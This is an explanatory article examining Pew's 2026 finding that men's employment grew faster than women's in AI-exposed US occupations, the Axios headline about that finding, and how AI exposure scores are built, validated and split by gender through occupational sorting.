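# Are women's jobs more vulnerable to AI than men's? The October 2026 Pew analysis and the evidence around it

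## What Axios reported and what Pew measured

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have tried to work out which jobs generative AI (which produces text, code and images on request) will change, and for whom. The effects may differ for women and men because they tend to work in different occupations. Most secretaries are women and most truck drivers are men, and chatbots are more useful for secretarial work than for driving a truck.

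On October 22, 2026, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center published *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026), which reported that men's employment had grown faster than women's in US occupations more exposed to AI. Workers without a bachelor's degree accounted for most of the gap. Four days later, the news site Axios covered the result in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* (Adkins, 2026), which said that women without four-year degrees were losing ground in more exposed jobs while men with similar schooling gained.

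Pew combined two government sources, O\*NET and the Current Population Survey (CPS). O\*NET is a Labor Department database of the tasks, activities and skills in each occupation, updated through ongoing surveys of workers with some help from occupation experts. Pew drew on it for an exposure score for each of 480 occupations. The CPS is a monthly survey of US households. Pew used it to count the men and women working in each occupation and to measure the change in employment between 2017–19 and the period from January 2023 to June 2026.

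### AI exposure

AI exposure is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with, and an exposure score is a number that ranks occupations by it. Accountants, software developers and financial managers rank near the top of Pew's 2026 score, and construction laborers and carpenters near the bottom, according to a staff report on the local news site FingerLakes1.com, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026). A score of zero marks the least exposed occupation that Pew studied, but AI could still help with some of the work in it.

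The words "do or help with" cover both cases where AI cuts jobs and cases where it leaves them in place or adds more. If new software halved the time each invoice takes, a firm with ten bookkeepers could let five go, keep all ten and take on twice as many clients, or cut its prices, win a lot of new business and hire an eleventh. The exposure score for bookkeeping would be the same in every case. Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023) gave the example of customer service agents, whom chatbots could replace or make more productive. It added that AI might also create new kinds of work, as the internet did with web development.

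Official statisticians are just as wary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes the US job figures, now sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), BLS warns that a high rating is not a forecast of job cuts or wages, or an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. It also warns that a low rating does not guarantee that a job is safe. The ratings are relative, so "very high" means high compared with other occupations. They also combine automation, where AI does a task in the worker's place, with augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. Euronews (2025), covering a report by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, wrote that researchers cannot use the methods behind these scores to predict whether AI will help or harm an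 exposed occupation.

Exposure also differs from actual use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about what they used generative AI for. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations, but far from all of them. Workers in many occupations used generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half did. Two receptionists with the same exposure score may therefore have had very different experiences of AI so far.

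Pew's 2026 analysis also found that employment in the most exposed occupations grew overall, which is a reason not to equate exposure with job loss.

### Association and cause

Pew found that the more exposed an occupation was to AI, the more men's employment growth exceeded women's. The claim that AI caused this association is stronger, because it implies that the gap would have been smaller or would not have opened without AI.

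The association could hold even if the causal claim were false. Suppose that after 2020 hospitals raised the pay of nursing aides, and many women left reception desks to take those jobs. The number of women working as receptionists would fall while the number of men held steady. Reception work is more exposed to AI than lifting and washing patients, so a gap between women and men would appear in a more exposed job, but hospital pay would have caused it, not AI.

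Much besides the release of ChatGPT happened between 2019 and 2023, most notably the pandemic. Pew left out 2020 to 2022, which keeps the worst of the pandemic out of the averages but not its after-effects. Comparing two blocks of years also can't show when a change happened. The gap might have opened in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, or in 2024.

Audoly, Guerin and Topa, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked for an AI effect on hiring in *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). If there were one, they reasoned, hiring in more and less exposed occupations should move together before ChatGPT's release, then diverge some time afterwards and stay apart. Quarterly data on US job postings did not fit that pattern. Postings for exposed occupations had begun to fall behind before 2022, showed no clear additional break afterwards, and stopped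 losing ground after 2023.

That is evidence against blaming AI for weak hiring in exposed jobs. It does not settle whether AI affects women and men differently, though, because job postings don't show who gets hired. AI could change who fills vacancies without changing the total number.

Smith cites the New York Fed's post as saying that it is too early to tell whether AI will bring job losses or job growth in the long run, and describes the gender gap only as an early sign. Adkins also cautions that the analysis does not establish whether AI caused the changes, but does so only in the last line of the Axios article, under a headline about "vulnerability to AI".

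### The two headlines

The two headlines make different comparisons. "Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's" compares the jobs women do with the jobs men do. Most readers will take it to mean that AI threatens secretaries more than truck drivers, and that women are more often secretaries. "Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations" compares men with women in the same kinds of work.

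Pew's main result cannot support that reading of the Axios headline. Pew compared men's and women's employment growth within the same occupation, then looked at whether the gap was wider in more exposed occupations. A secretary's exposure score is the same whether the secretary is a woman or a man, so the comparison cannot show which sex holds the more exposed jobs.

The Axios headline has some basis in Pew's background on who works where, which Adkins also reports. Men without four-year degrees cluster in truck driving, construction and freight moving, where exposure is low. Women with similar schooling more often work as secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, where AI could do more of the work. This background does compare women's jobs with men's, but it covers only workers without four-year degrees, and it is context for Pew's finding rather than the finding itself.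 It also makes the growth in men's employment in highly exposed jobs less encouraging for men, since only a small share of those without degrees work in these jobs.

An older Pew study, which directly compared women's and men's exposure using an earlier scoring method, fits the Axios headline much better. It estimated that 21% of women and 17% of men worked in the most exposed occupations in 2022, a difference that came from the types of jobs they held. Even so, "vulnerability" would have been an odd word for this exposure, because workers in the most exposed jobs earned more, averaging $33 an hour compared with $20 in the least exposed. College graduates were also more than twice as likely as workers with only a high school diploma to hold one of the most exposed jobs.

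Whether women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's depends on what counts as AI. In *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, Cerquitelli (2026) found that mostly female occupations were more exposed to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while exposure to AI innovation more broadly was concentrated in mostly male occupations.

### Three claims in one word

Part of the problem is that "vulnerability" can refer to at least three separate claims. The exposure claim is that women's jobs are more exposed to AI than men's. The growth claim is that women's employment has grown less than men's where exposure is high. The recovery claim is that women would find it harder than men to recover after losing an exposed job. Researchers use the term "adaptive capacity" for how well the workers in an occupation could recover from losing their jobs.

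These need not go together, though they sound as if they should and people often confuse them. Three hypothetical towns each start with 100 women and 100 men in work. Everyone either keeps books, which is highly exposed to AI, or repairs roofs, which is hardly exposed.

| | Northtown | Midtown | Southtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers at the start | 80 women, 20 men | 50 women, 50 men | 50 women, 50 men |
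| Bookkeepers five years later | 88 women, 22 men | 50 women, 60 men | 55 women, 55 men |
| Time a laid-off bookkeeper needs to find a comparable job | One month | One month | One year for women, one month for men |

In Northtown, only the exposure claim is true. Women are four times as likely as men to be bookkeepers, the exposed job, but the numbers of female and male bookkeepers both grew by 10%, and anyone laid off recovers quickly. In Midtown, only the growth claim is true. The town started with equal numbers of female and male bookkeepers, then the number of men rose by a fifth while the number of women stayed the same. In Southtown, only the recovery claim is true. You would see no sign of a problem in the employment figures there until a firm closed.

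If bookkeeping in Northtown shrank by 10% for both sexes instead of growing, eight women and two men would lose their jobs. Women would fare worse, but a comparison like Pew's would find no gap, because women's and men's employment in bookkeeping would fall at the same rate. So AI could harm women disproportionately through the jobs they hold without this showing up in Pew's main result. In Midtown, by contrast, Pew's method would find a large gap even though women's jobs were no more exposed than men's.

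Real data also show that women and men can have similar exposure to AI but different job growth. *Algorithm and Eve*, an OECD policy brief covering 22 countries, found that women's and men's overall exposure was roughly equal. Between 2012 and 2022, employment grew faster in the more exposed occupations, and in highly exposed ones women's employment grew faster than men's, the opposite of the growth claim. The period ended just as ChatGPT arrived, so these findings don't rebut Pew's. The OECD doubted that AI had created work better suited to women and pointed instead to women entering professions that men had dominated. Women's share of chief executives, for instance, rose from 25% to 32%. The gap in women's favor therefore probably had little to do with AI, and the same could be true of a gap in men's favor.

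Greater exposure can also show up as slower employment growth for women overall. Fortune (2026) reported on payroll research by Stanford and the company ADP, which found weaker employment growth for women aged 22 to 25 than for men of that age. One reason the researchers gave was that women were more likely to work in exposed occupations. If exposed occupations are the ones losing young workers, this would produce a gap even if young women and men fared equally well within every occupation.

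The recovery claim needs different evidence, because knowing that AI could do much of someone's job does not show how that person would fare after losing it. CBS News' *AI poses bigger threat in jobs with more women, study finds* reports that researchers estimated roughly 70% of workers in exposed roles could probably move to a new job with comparable earnings if they lost their current one. Many of those workers are in fields such as marketing, finance and science, where exposure is high and skills transfer well. Pew's 2026 analysis has no bearing on this, because Pew counted people in work and did not follow anyone who lost a job. A fall in the number of women working as receptionists would look the same in Pew's count whether the women who left had spent a year unemployed, retired or moved to something better.

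## How an occupation gets an AI exposure score

Most researchers build exposure scores in roughly the same way. They take an occupation's tasks from O\*NET, rate how much of each task AI could do or help with, and combine the ratings into one number, giving the important tasks more weight. Then they match O\*NET's occupations to those in the survey they use to count workers. The rating is the hard part, because it means deciding how much of, say, a receptionist's phone work a chatbot could take over.

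### How Pew did it in 2023

Pew Research Center's older study illustrates the steps well because Pew published its working for one occupation, mechanical drafters, who draw plans for machinery.

The analysts began with 41 broad work activities, such as working with computers, that O\*NET lists for every occupation. Using their collective judgment, they put 16 in a high-exposure group, 16 in a medium group and nine in a low group.

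O\*NET also rates how important each activity is in each occupation, from 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important). For mechanical drafters, working with computers gets 4.72, while monitoring and controlling resources, another high-exposure activity, gets 1.82. Pew averaged the ratings within each exposure group, which gave drafters 3.28 for high-exposure activities, 2.88 for medium and 2.16 for low. It then divided the high-exposure average by the sum of all three, which for drafters is 3.28 divided by 8.32, or 0.39. Pew ranked all the occupations by this figure and called the top quarter the most exposed.

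This method treats every occupation as involving at least a little of every activity, so the scores bunch together. People who service vending and amusement machines scored 0.36, not far below the drafters, which put them in the top quarter for exposure. They were also in the top quarter of a separate ranking by low-exposure activities. Pew noticed that this placed them among both the most and the least exposed workers, and left them on both lists.

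The last step was to match the scores to people. O\*NET has about 900 occupations and the CPS fewer than 500, so Pew had to merge some. For instance, O\*NET has a separate entry for treasurers and controllers, but the CPS counts them as financial managers, so Pew averaged the two sets of ratings. When it merged broader groups, such as the various kinds of education administrator, it gave more weight to the jobs with more workers. This left 485 occupations, and some of their scores are averages over fairly different jobs.

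### Pew's 2026 score

The 2026 score is a new measure on a new scale, so it can't be compared with the 2023 score. Pew took its task information from a later version of O\*NET (30.3) and focused on the important tasks in each occupation. Smith shows the results on a scale from 0 to 3.5. *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* gives scores for eight of the 480 occupations.

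| Occupation | Pew's 2026 exposure score |
|---|---|
| Construction laborers | 0.70 |
| Carpenters | 0.80 |
| Home health aides | 1.14 |
| Medical assistants | 1.54 |
| Bank tellers | 1.64 |
| Accountants and auditors | 3.09 |
| Software developers | 3.10 |
| Financial managers | 3.20 |

As you might expect, jobs that involve a lot of reading, writing and analyzing information score highest. Ratios between scores aren't meaningful, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero exposure. Software developers aren't "almost four times as exposed" as carpenters, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't four times as warm as 5. Differences between scores are more useful. Pew reports employment growth for each extra point of exposure, and one point is slightly more than the difference between carpenters and bank tellers.

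None of the eight examples scores between bank tellers at 1.64 and accountants at 3.09, a gap covering about 40% of the scale. This is unfortunate because secretaries, receptionists and customer service representatives, the jobs that matter most for women without degrees, score somewhere from the middle upward.

The results can also change a good deal depending on who or what judged the tasks. Adkins told Axios readers only that Pew "used Department of Labor data" to score the occupations, which could leave the impression that the government did the scoring. The Labor Department describes the work but doesn't judge its exposure to AI. That judgment has to come from analysts, as in Pew's 2023 study, from outside experts, or from an AI model. Axios readers can't tell which of these Pew used in 2026.

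### Rating tasks by the time AI would save

In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania used both people and an AI model to rate more than 19,000 O\*NET tasks. The raters judged whether a large language model could at least halve the time each task takes with no loss of quality.

A task counts as 1 if a chatbot like ChatGPT could do this by itself. It counts as 0.5 if someone would first have to build additional software around the model, because that takes further investment. Otherwise it counts as 0. The occupation's score is the weighted average:

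exposure = (share of tasks a chatbot alone could speed up) + 0.5 × (share that would need added software)

O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental, and core tasks get double weight. The table applies the formula to a receptionist, using six invented tasks with invented ratings.

| Task | Type | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine questions by email | Core | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
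| Answer and transfer phone calls | Core | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Book appointments | Core | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Greet visitors and sign them in | Core | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Type up letters | Supplemental | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Take in parcels | Supplemental | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | | 0.50 |

The receptionist job scores 0.50. If a second rater gave phone calls a 0 because callers hate talking to machines, the score would drop to 0.40. If a third rater thought chatbots could already handle calls without extra software and gave them a 1, the score would be 0.60. Disagreement about one task can therefore move this occupation's score by 0.2, which is close to the standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 0.21 across all occupations in the human ratings.

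The half weight for tasks that need added software matters just as much. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated a low version of the score, which leaves those tasks out, and a high version, which counts them in full. The receptionist gets 0.30 on the low version and 0.70 on the high one. The middle version gives 0.50 both to an occupation where a chatbot could speed up half the tasks today and to one where it could speed up every task, but only with added software.

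The human raters were the researchers, who labeled the clearly physical activities, and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. They knew language models well but mostly didn't know the occupations they were rating, which the researchers acknowledge as a weakness. GPT-4 rated the tasks separately, and its ratings matched the human ones about 66% of the time. When the team slightly reworded GPT-4's instructions, its new ratings matched its earlier ones 76% of the time.

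Some of this disagreement averages out when you combine the tasks, and the human and GPT-4 scores were much closer for whole occupations. But on the high version of the score, the human raters labeled 15 occupations as fully exposed, while GPT-4 labeled 86. Legal secretaries were among GPT-4's 86, so using its scores instead of the human ones could make women's office jobs look more exposed.

Weighting also produced some odd scores, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Eloundou and colleagues attributed this to ignoring how important each task is to the job. Presumably a barber's bookkeeping counted for about as much as cutting hair. Doubling the weight of core tasks is a crude fix, but the team found that using O\*NET's finer importance ratings did not significantly change the overall findings.

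### Scores from chatbot conversations

Chatbot companies can look at what people ask AI to do instead of guessing what it could do. For its Economic Index, Anthropic matched conversations with its chatbot, Claude, to O\*NET tasks and the occupations they belong to. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) combines the resulting task figures into occupation-level scores and uses them to update Pew's 2023 findings.

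Microsoft's version is more elaborate. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from the first nine months of 2024, separating what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user is operating office equipment, while the AI is training someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the user's work activities and the AI's did not overlap at all.

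This separation is useful for scoring clerical work. When a person asks Copilot a question instead of calling a front desk, the AI provides information, as a receptionist would. A measure based only on the user's side would count that chat toward occupations that gather information, such as journalism, but not toward receptionist work.

For each activity in an occupation, Tomlinson and colleagues multiplied the activity's share of the occupation by how often the AI completed the request and by how often it could handle at least a moderate share of the activity. Suppose (with made-up figures) that giving out information is 20% of a receptionist's job, Copilot completes 80% of such requests, and it can handle at least a moderate share of the activity in half of the conversations. The activity then adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 to the occupation's score. Activities that make up less than 0.05%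 of all Copilot use add nothing. The researchers calculated one total for the user's side and one for the AI's, then averaged them.

Usage scores aren't necessarily more reliable than ratings. Microsoft doesn't know what its users do for a living, so a high score for receptionists means that people use Copilot for the kinds of things receptionists do, though none of those people may be receptionists. Anthropic's method has a related problem, because it assigns each conversation to a single task and therefore a single occupation. An accountant who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet script could count towards programmers' exposure.

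Bick and colleagues, who surveyed workers, found that scores based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. The logs also differ by company. Tomlinson and colleagues found much less computing and mathematical work in Copilot conversations than Anthropic had found in Claude's, so a ranking of occupations by use partly depends on which chatbot's logs the researchers could access.

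### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

BLS combined five outside sources to create the exposure categories it released in August 2026, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Three compare AI's abilities with what each occupation requires, and two draw on Claude and Copilot use. The top category, "very high", has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives.

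Combining sources reduces the effect of any single source's quirks, but not of flaws they share. BLS lists several such flaws, including that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of separate pieces and ignore how the pieces depend on each other. In the earlier receptionist example, if someone has to sit at the front desk to greet visitors anyway, a firm that automates the emails and appointments still needs to pay a receptionist, and the score of 0.50 doesn't reflect that. In another office, where visitors are rare, the same score might mean half as many receptionists.

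The sources are also old. The three that estimate what AI could do assume abilities no later than mid-2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. On one widely used coding test, AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025).

The BLS ranking is based on what AI could do in 2023. Because it only compares occupations with each other, it could still hold if AI had improved evenly at everything since then, but that seems unlikely. TechInformed reports that BLS expects advances in speech and language processing to let computers handle more customer service interactions. Better speech processing affects people who answer phones far more than people who edit manuscripts, so the ranking may put phone work too low. The Eloundou ratings have the same problem because they were written with 2023 models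 in mind.

### Where the measures disagree

The measures mostly agree on broad groups of occupations, such as sales or construction. Tomlinson and colleagues compared their Copilot scores with the Eloundou ratings and found a correlation of 0.91 across these groups (where 1 would be perfect agreement) and 0.73 across individual occupations. A correlation of 0.73 means that one measure accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. Both rate office work as more exposed than building work, but they are less consistent about which office jobs are the most exposed.

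Other pairs of measures agree less. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank, sorted occupations into exposure quintiles using an older score that matches AI's capabilities to the abilities each job needs. Eloundou and colleagues compared that score and several others with their own ratings. After they accounted for the other scores, the older score mostly had no clear relationship with their ratings. They suggested that scoring abilities and scoring tasks may capture different things about a job.

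Bank tellers show how this can happen. Pew puts them near the middle of its scale, just above medical assistants. Some of their work, such as answering questions about accounts, looks easy for a chatbot, but they also hand over cash. Eloundou and colleagues use the example of a similar job, gambling cage workers, who cash checks in casinos. O\*NET files that task under a general activity, carrying out sales or other financial transactions, which also covers an online merchant emailing a receipt. AI can help much more with the email than with the cash. Tellers are likely to look as exposed as online merchants if you rate the general activity, but they'll look much less exposed if you rate the specific task.

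The score given to a job like this can change a study's conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that women's employment grew by 5% among home health aides, fell by 20% among bank tellers, and grew by 5% among accountants. If the three jobs have exposure scores of 1, 2 and 3, the best-fitting straight line through the points is flat, so exposure seems unrelated to women's job growth. If tellers instead score 3, the same as accountants, the line slopes downward, and women's employment growth appears to fall by about 6 percentage points for each point of exposure, even though the employment figures are the same.

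Pew had 480 occupations instead of three, so no single score could distort the result this much. But having more occupations doesn't cancel out errors that many of them share. Receptionists, bank tellers and customer service representatives, for example, all spend much of the day answering routine questions. A rater who misjudges how well AI answers routine questions will score all three wrong in the same direction, and women without degrees often work in jobs like these.

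The exposure claim from the previous section depends less on the choice of measure than the growth claim does. The measures mostly agree on the broad ranking, which is enough to show that secretaries are more exposed than truck drivers. But showing that the gap between men's and women's employment growth widens as exposure rises also requires the jobs in between to be in roughly the right order. Rerunning Pew's comparison with the Eloundou ratings and the Copilot scores would be a good check on whether that pattern still appears.

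### How far to trust the scores

The think tank Equitable Growth is wary of how people use exposure scores. Its *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* points out that studies based on these scores have found positive, negative and neutral effects on employment. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations, while the Yale Budget Lab found no evidence that language models were affecting US employment or wages. The OECD's findings, from before ChatGPT, were positive.

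Equitable Growth calls the scores "conjecture" and objects mainly that nobody can yet check them against what AI eventually does to jobs. It also cites work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who found that AI-assisted scores change substantially depending on which model does the rating. Any bias in the model carries over into every study that uses its scores, so it would help Axios readers to know who or what rated Pew's tasks.

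The conflicting results are weaker evidence against exposure scores than they seem. Equitable Growth says they are unsurprising, because some studies follow firms and others follow workers, and they calculate exposure in different ways. Highly exposed occupations also have different job prospects. The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* (2025) adapted Pew's 2023 method and compared exposure with official job projections. Among the exposed occupations, accountants and information security analysts were projected to grow, while payroll clerks and customer service representatives were projected to shrink. A study with more accountants in its sample could easily reach a more optimistic conclusion than one with more payroll clerks, even if both used the same accurate scores.

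There is also some evidence that the scores predict what people use AI for. Eloundou and colleagues published their ratings in 2023, before any of the conversations in Microsoft's data took place, and the ratings matched people's later use of Copilot fairly well. This isn't a fully independent test, because Microsoft also relied on O\*NET and had an OpenAI model classify the conversations, so the two measures may share some mistakes. The comparison also doesn't show whether people lose their jobs when AI is used for their work.

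Some uses of exposure scores also require less precision than others. EIG's score puts dancers and construction helpers at the bottom, as any sensible measure of exposure to chatbots probably would. A study that compares the top fifth of occupations with the bottom fifth can therefore tolerate many errors in scoring occupations such as bank tellers. Pew's finding that a gap widens with each point of exposure depends more on precise scores, so I would put less weight on the exact change per point than on its direction.

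Researchers mostly defend the scores on practical grounds, because the US has no detailed public data on how each occupation uses AI. Equitable Growth accepts exposure scores as a useful stand-in until it does. Surveys like the one by Bick and colleagues are starting to provide that data. They show how many people in an occupation use AI and for which tasks, which neither O\*NET nor chat logs can show. But surveys of workers miss jobs that AI has already replaced, such as that of a receptionist whose clinic now uses a phone bot.

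## Why women and men work in differently exposed jobs

Female and male receptionists get the same exposure score, so women as a group can score higher than men only because of occupational sorting, the tendency of women and men to work in different occupations.

Sorting into different occupations accounts for all of the gap in exposure scores, partly because of how the scores are designed. The OECD points out that they can't distinguish a woman in an entry-level science job from her more experienced male colleague, even if their work and use of AI are quite different. It cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to say they had used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks. Sorting therefore doesn't explain all of the difference in how women and men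 encounter AI at work.

### Calculating a group's average exposure

To find the average exposure of a group, you multiply the share of the group in each occupation by that occupation's score, then add up the results:

average exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of the group in the occupation × the occupation's exposure score)

The table applies this to an economy with four occupations and equal numbers of women and men. All the figures are invented.

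| Occupation | Exposure score | Share of women | Share of men | Women: share × score | Men: share × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 2.4 | 40% | 10% | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Home health aide | 1.0 | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Construction laborer | 0.5 | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Software developer | 3.0 | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Average exposure | | | | 1.71 | 1.49 |

Women's average exposure score is 0.22 points higher than men's, and construction laborers contribute more to the gap than secretaries do. Construction scores 1.1 points below the average of 1.6 for all workers, and men's share in construction is 40 percentage points larger than women's, which adds 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 points to the gap. Secretarial work scores 0.8 points above the average, and women's share is 30 percentage points larger than men's, which adds 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points.

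The other two occupations narrow the gap. Home health work scores 0.6 below the average and attracts more women, which reduces the gap by 0.18. Software development scores 1.4 above the average and attracts more men, which reduces the gap by another 0.28, to 0.22.

The result is fairly sensitive to which jobs women and men hold. If half the female secretaries retrained as home health aides and male secretaries kept their jobs, women's average exposure would drop to 1.43 and men, still at 1.49, would become the more exposed group, even with no change in what AI can do.

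### The jobs behind the US gap

The office and building workers in the example resemble workers in the jobs that Adkins listed for people without four-year degrees. The women's jobs were secretary, receptionist and customer service representative, and the men's were truck driver, construction worker and freight mover. Some of these jobs are held almost entirely by one sex. Women held between 93% and 97% of US secretary and administrative assistant jobs from 2000 to 2019, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (2025) reported.

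Men's low-exposure jobs contribute a good deal to the US gap. In its older study, Pew Research Center found that 24% of men worked in the least exposed occupations in 2022 and 17% in the most exposed. Women were about equally likely to be in either group. Pew attributed the pattern among men to physical work such as construction, production and repair.

Women in highly exposed jobs are concentrated in fewer occupations than men are. Of the 14.6 million women in Pew's most exposed occupations, 5.8 million (40%) worked in the five most common, which were mostly administrative. Among the nearly 13 million men, the top five accounted for 3.6 million (28%), including about 825,000 sales representatives. If AI turned out to be unusually good or bad at office administration, that would affect a much larger share of the exposed women than of the exposed men.

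Education also matters, but differently for men and women. Cerquitelli found that among mostly male occupations, AI exposure was concentrated in the higher-skilled and better-paid ones, while among mostly female occupations it was fairly uniform across the pay scale. Male engineers work at desks and male roofers don't, but a woman without a degree may well work at a desk too. The OECD makes the same point about clerks, who are highly exposed, mostly women, and typically don't need a degree.

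This suggests that the exposure gap should be wider among workers without degrees than among graduates. It doesn't explain why the gap in employment growth that Pew found in 2026 was also concentrated among workers without degrees. Pew compared women and men within the same occupation, so that gap can't come directly from more women than men working as secretaries.

The OECD lists several likely reasons why few women work in technology: stereotypes that put girls off science early, few role models, discrimination in hiring, and working conditions that drive some women away. Seo and Chung, in *When AI Met Gender*, a report from King's College London, add that women do more of the unpaid care at home, which leaves them less time to learn new skills. These reasons explain the shortage of women in programming better than the large number of women in secretarial work.

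The sorting of women and men into different jobs has increased in some fields and decreased in others. The American Institute for Boys and Men reports that men's share of US education jobs fell from 40% in 1968 to 26% today, and their share of healthcare practitioners from 37% to 23%. Across the 22 countries in the OECD's data, women's share of science and engineering professionals rose from 27% to 31% between 2012 and 2022. These occupations are among the most exposed on the OECD's measure, so women's progress there raises their average exposure, though few people would say it makes them more vulnerable.

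### Care and health work

Many women work in nursing, child care and home health care, where AI can do much less than in office jobs. This is one reason the exposure gap between women and men is smaller than it would be if most women worked in offices and most men on building sites.

Pew Research Center illustrated this with nannies. Its analysts judged that AI alone couldn't assist and care for others or perform general physical activities, both of which are essential to a nanny's job. The activities Pew considered least exposed to AI averaged 3.03 for nannies on O\*NET's importance scale, while the most exposed activities averaged 2.36. For mechanical drafters, the most exposed activities averaged 3.28.

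Care work lowers women's average exposure by less than you might expect, though. On Pew's 2026 score, home health aides and medical assistants are both more exposed than carpenters and construction laborers. Home health aides are almost certainly less exposed than receptionists. Some other mostly female professions don't lower the average at all. The OECD, for example, rates teaching about as exposed as clerical work.

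AI can also affect care workers whose jobs have low exposure scores. Goldman, Coan and Gallagher Robbins (2026) doubt that AI will fully automate care jobs, because these need physical presence and human connection. But in *AI and Emerging Risks for Women Workers*, their brief for the advocacy group National Partnership for Women & Families, they warn that employers use algorithms to schedule, monitor and evaluate care workers, which can make the jobs worse without replacing anyone. Exposure scores don't measure this effect, because they rate how much of a worker's own tasks AI could do.

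### How big the exposure gap is

Some estimates put the gap at a few percentage points, while others find several times as many women as men in exposed jobs. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers counted.

Pew's 2023 study, now mainly of historical interest, found one of the smaller gaps, with 21% of women and 17% of men in the most exposed occupations. Women made up about 53% of the workers in these occupations, only slightly more than their share of the workforce. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, who updated Pew's findings with data on Claude use, also found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations.

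A different use of the Claude data gives a larger gap. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a study for Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) counted a task toward an occupation's exposure only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people were already using Claude for it at work. They gave full weight to tasks that Claude carried out by itself and half weight to tasks where it helped a person. Computer programmers had the highest exposure, with 75% of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were also in the top ten, at 67%. Cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics were among the 30% of workers with no coverage.

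The two economists then used the Current Population Survey to see who held these jobs from August to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Workers in the most exposed quarter were 16 percentage points more likely to be women than workers with no coverage. That gap is much larger than Pew's four points, but it measures something different. Pew compared the share of women who work in exposed jobs with the share of men who do, while Massenkoff and McCrory compared women's share of two groups at opposite ends of the ranking, leaving out the nearly half of workers in between. The exposed group also earned 47% more on average, so it did not consist only of clerks.

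For other countries, the main source is the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labor agency. Its brief *Gen AI, occupational segregation and gender equality in the world of work* (2026) reported that 29% of mostly female occupations were exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of mostly male ones. The shares in the categories with the highest risk of automation were 16% and 3%.

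These percentages are shares of occupations, not of women and men. The human resources site People Matters reports that the ILO looked at 436 occupations and classed 82 as female-dominated and 89 as male-dominated. So the 29% is about 24 female-dominated occupations, and the 16% is about 14 male-dominated ones. An occupation with ten thousand workers counts as much as one with ten million, and the comparison leaves out the 61% of occupations with a more even mix.

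A 2025 ILO study counted workers instead and broke the figures down by country income. The United Nations University reports that 34% of employment in high-income countries had some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's employment and 3.5% of men's fell into the highest-risk category. The university described this as triple the automation risk, though the ratio is closer to 2.7, and more than nine in ten employed women in these countries worked outside that category.

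According to the Manila Bulletin (2026), the ILO's brief found women more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analyzed. In several, including the Philippines, more than 40% of women's employment was exposed. Many women therefore work in exposed jobs even in some countries that aren't rich.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reached a similar result across 138 countries, finding that women were more exposed than men in most of them. Men were more exposed by the widest margins in countries where women's work was still concentrated in farming and other less exposed occupations. This is good evidence that the gap depends on how women and men sort into occupations, because typing is no less exposed in those countries but fewer women do it for a living.

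### Why short lists make the gap look bigger

The most striking figures come from research on who works in a small number of selected occupations. The Conversation's *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed* (2026) used scores from Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that rates how far AI could automate the tasks in every occupation. Of the 20 occupations with the highest scores, 15 were mostly female, four were balanced and one, financial dealers, was moderately male. Of the 20 with the lowest scores, 17 were mostly male.

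Goldman and colleagues did a similar analysis for the US and found that 83% of workers in the 15 occupations they studied were women, although women make up only 47% of the workforce. Women were at least half of the workers in every occupation except property appraisers and assessors. They took the occupations from research by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre and counted the workers in Census Bureau survey data for 2019 to 2023, including anyone who had worked in the previous 12 months.

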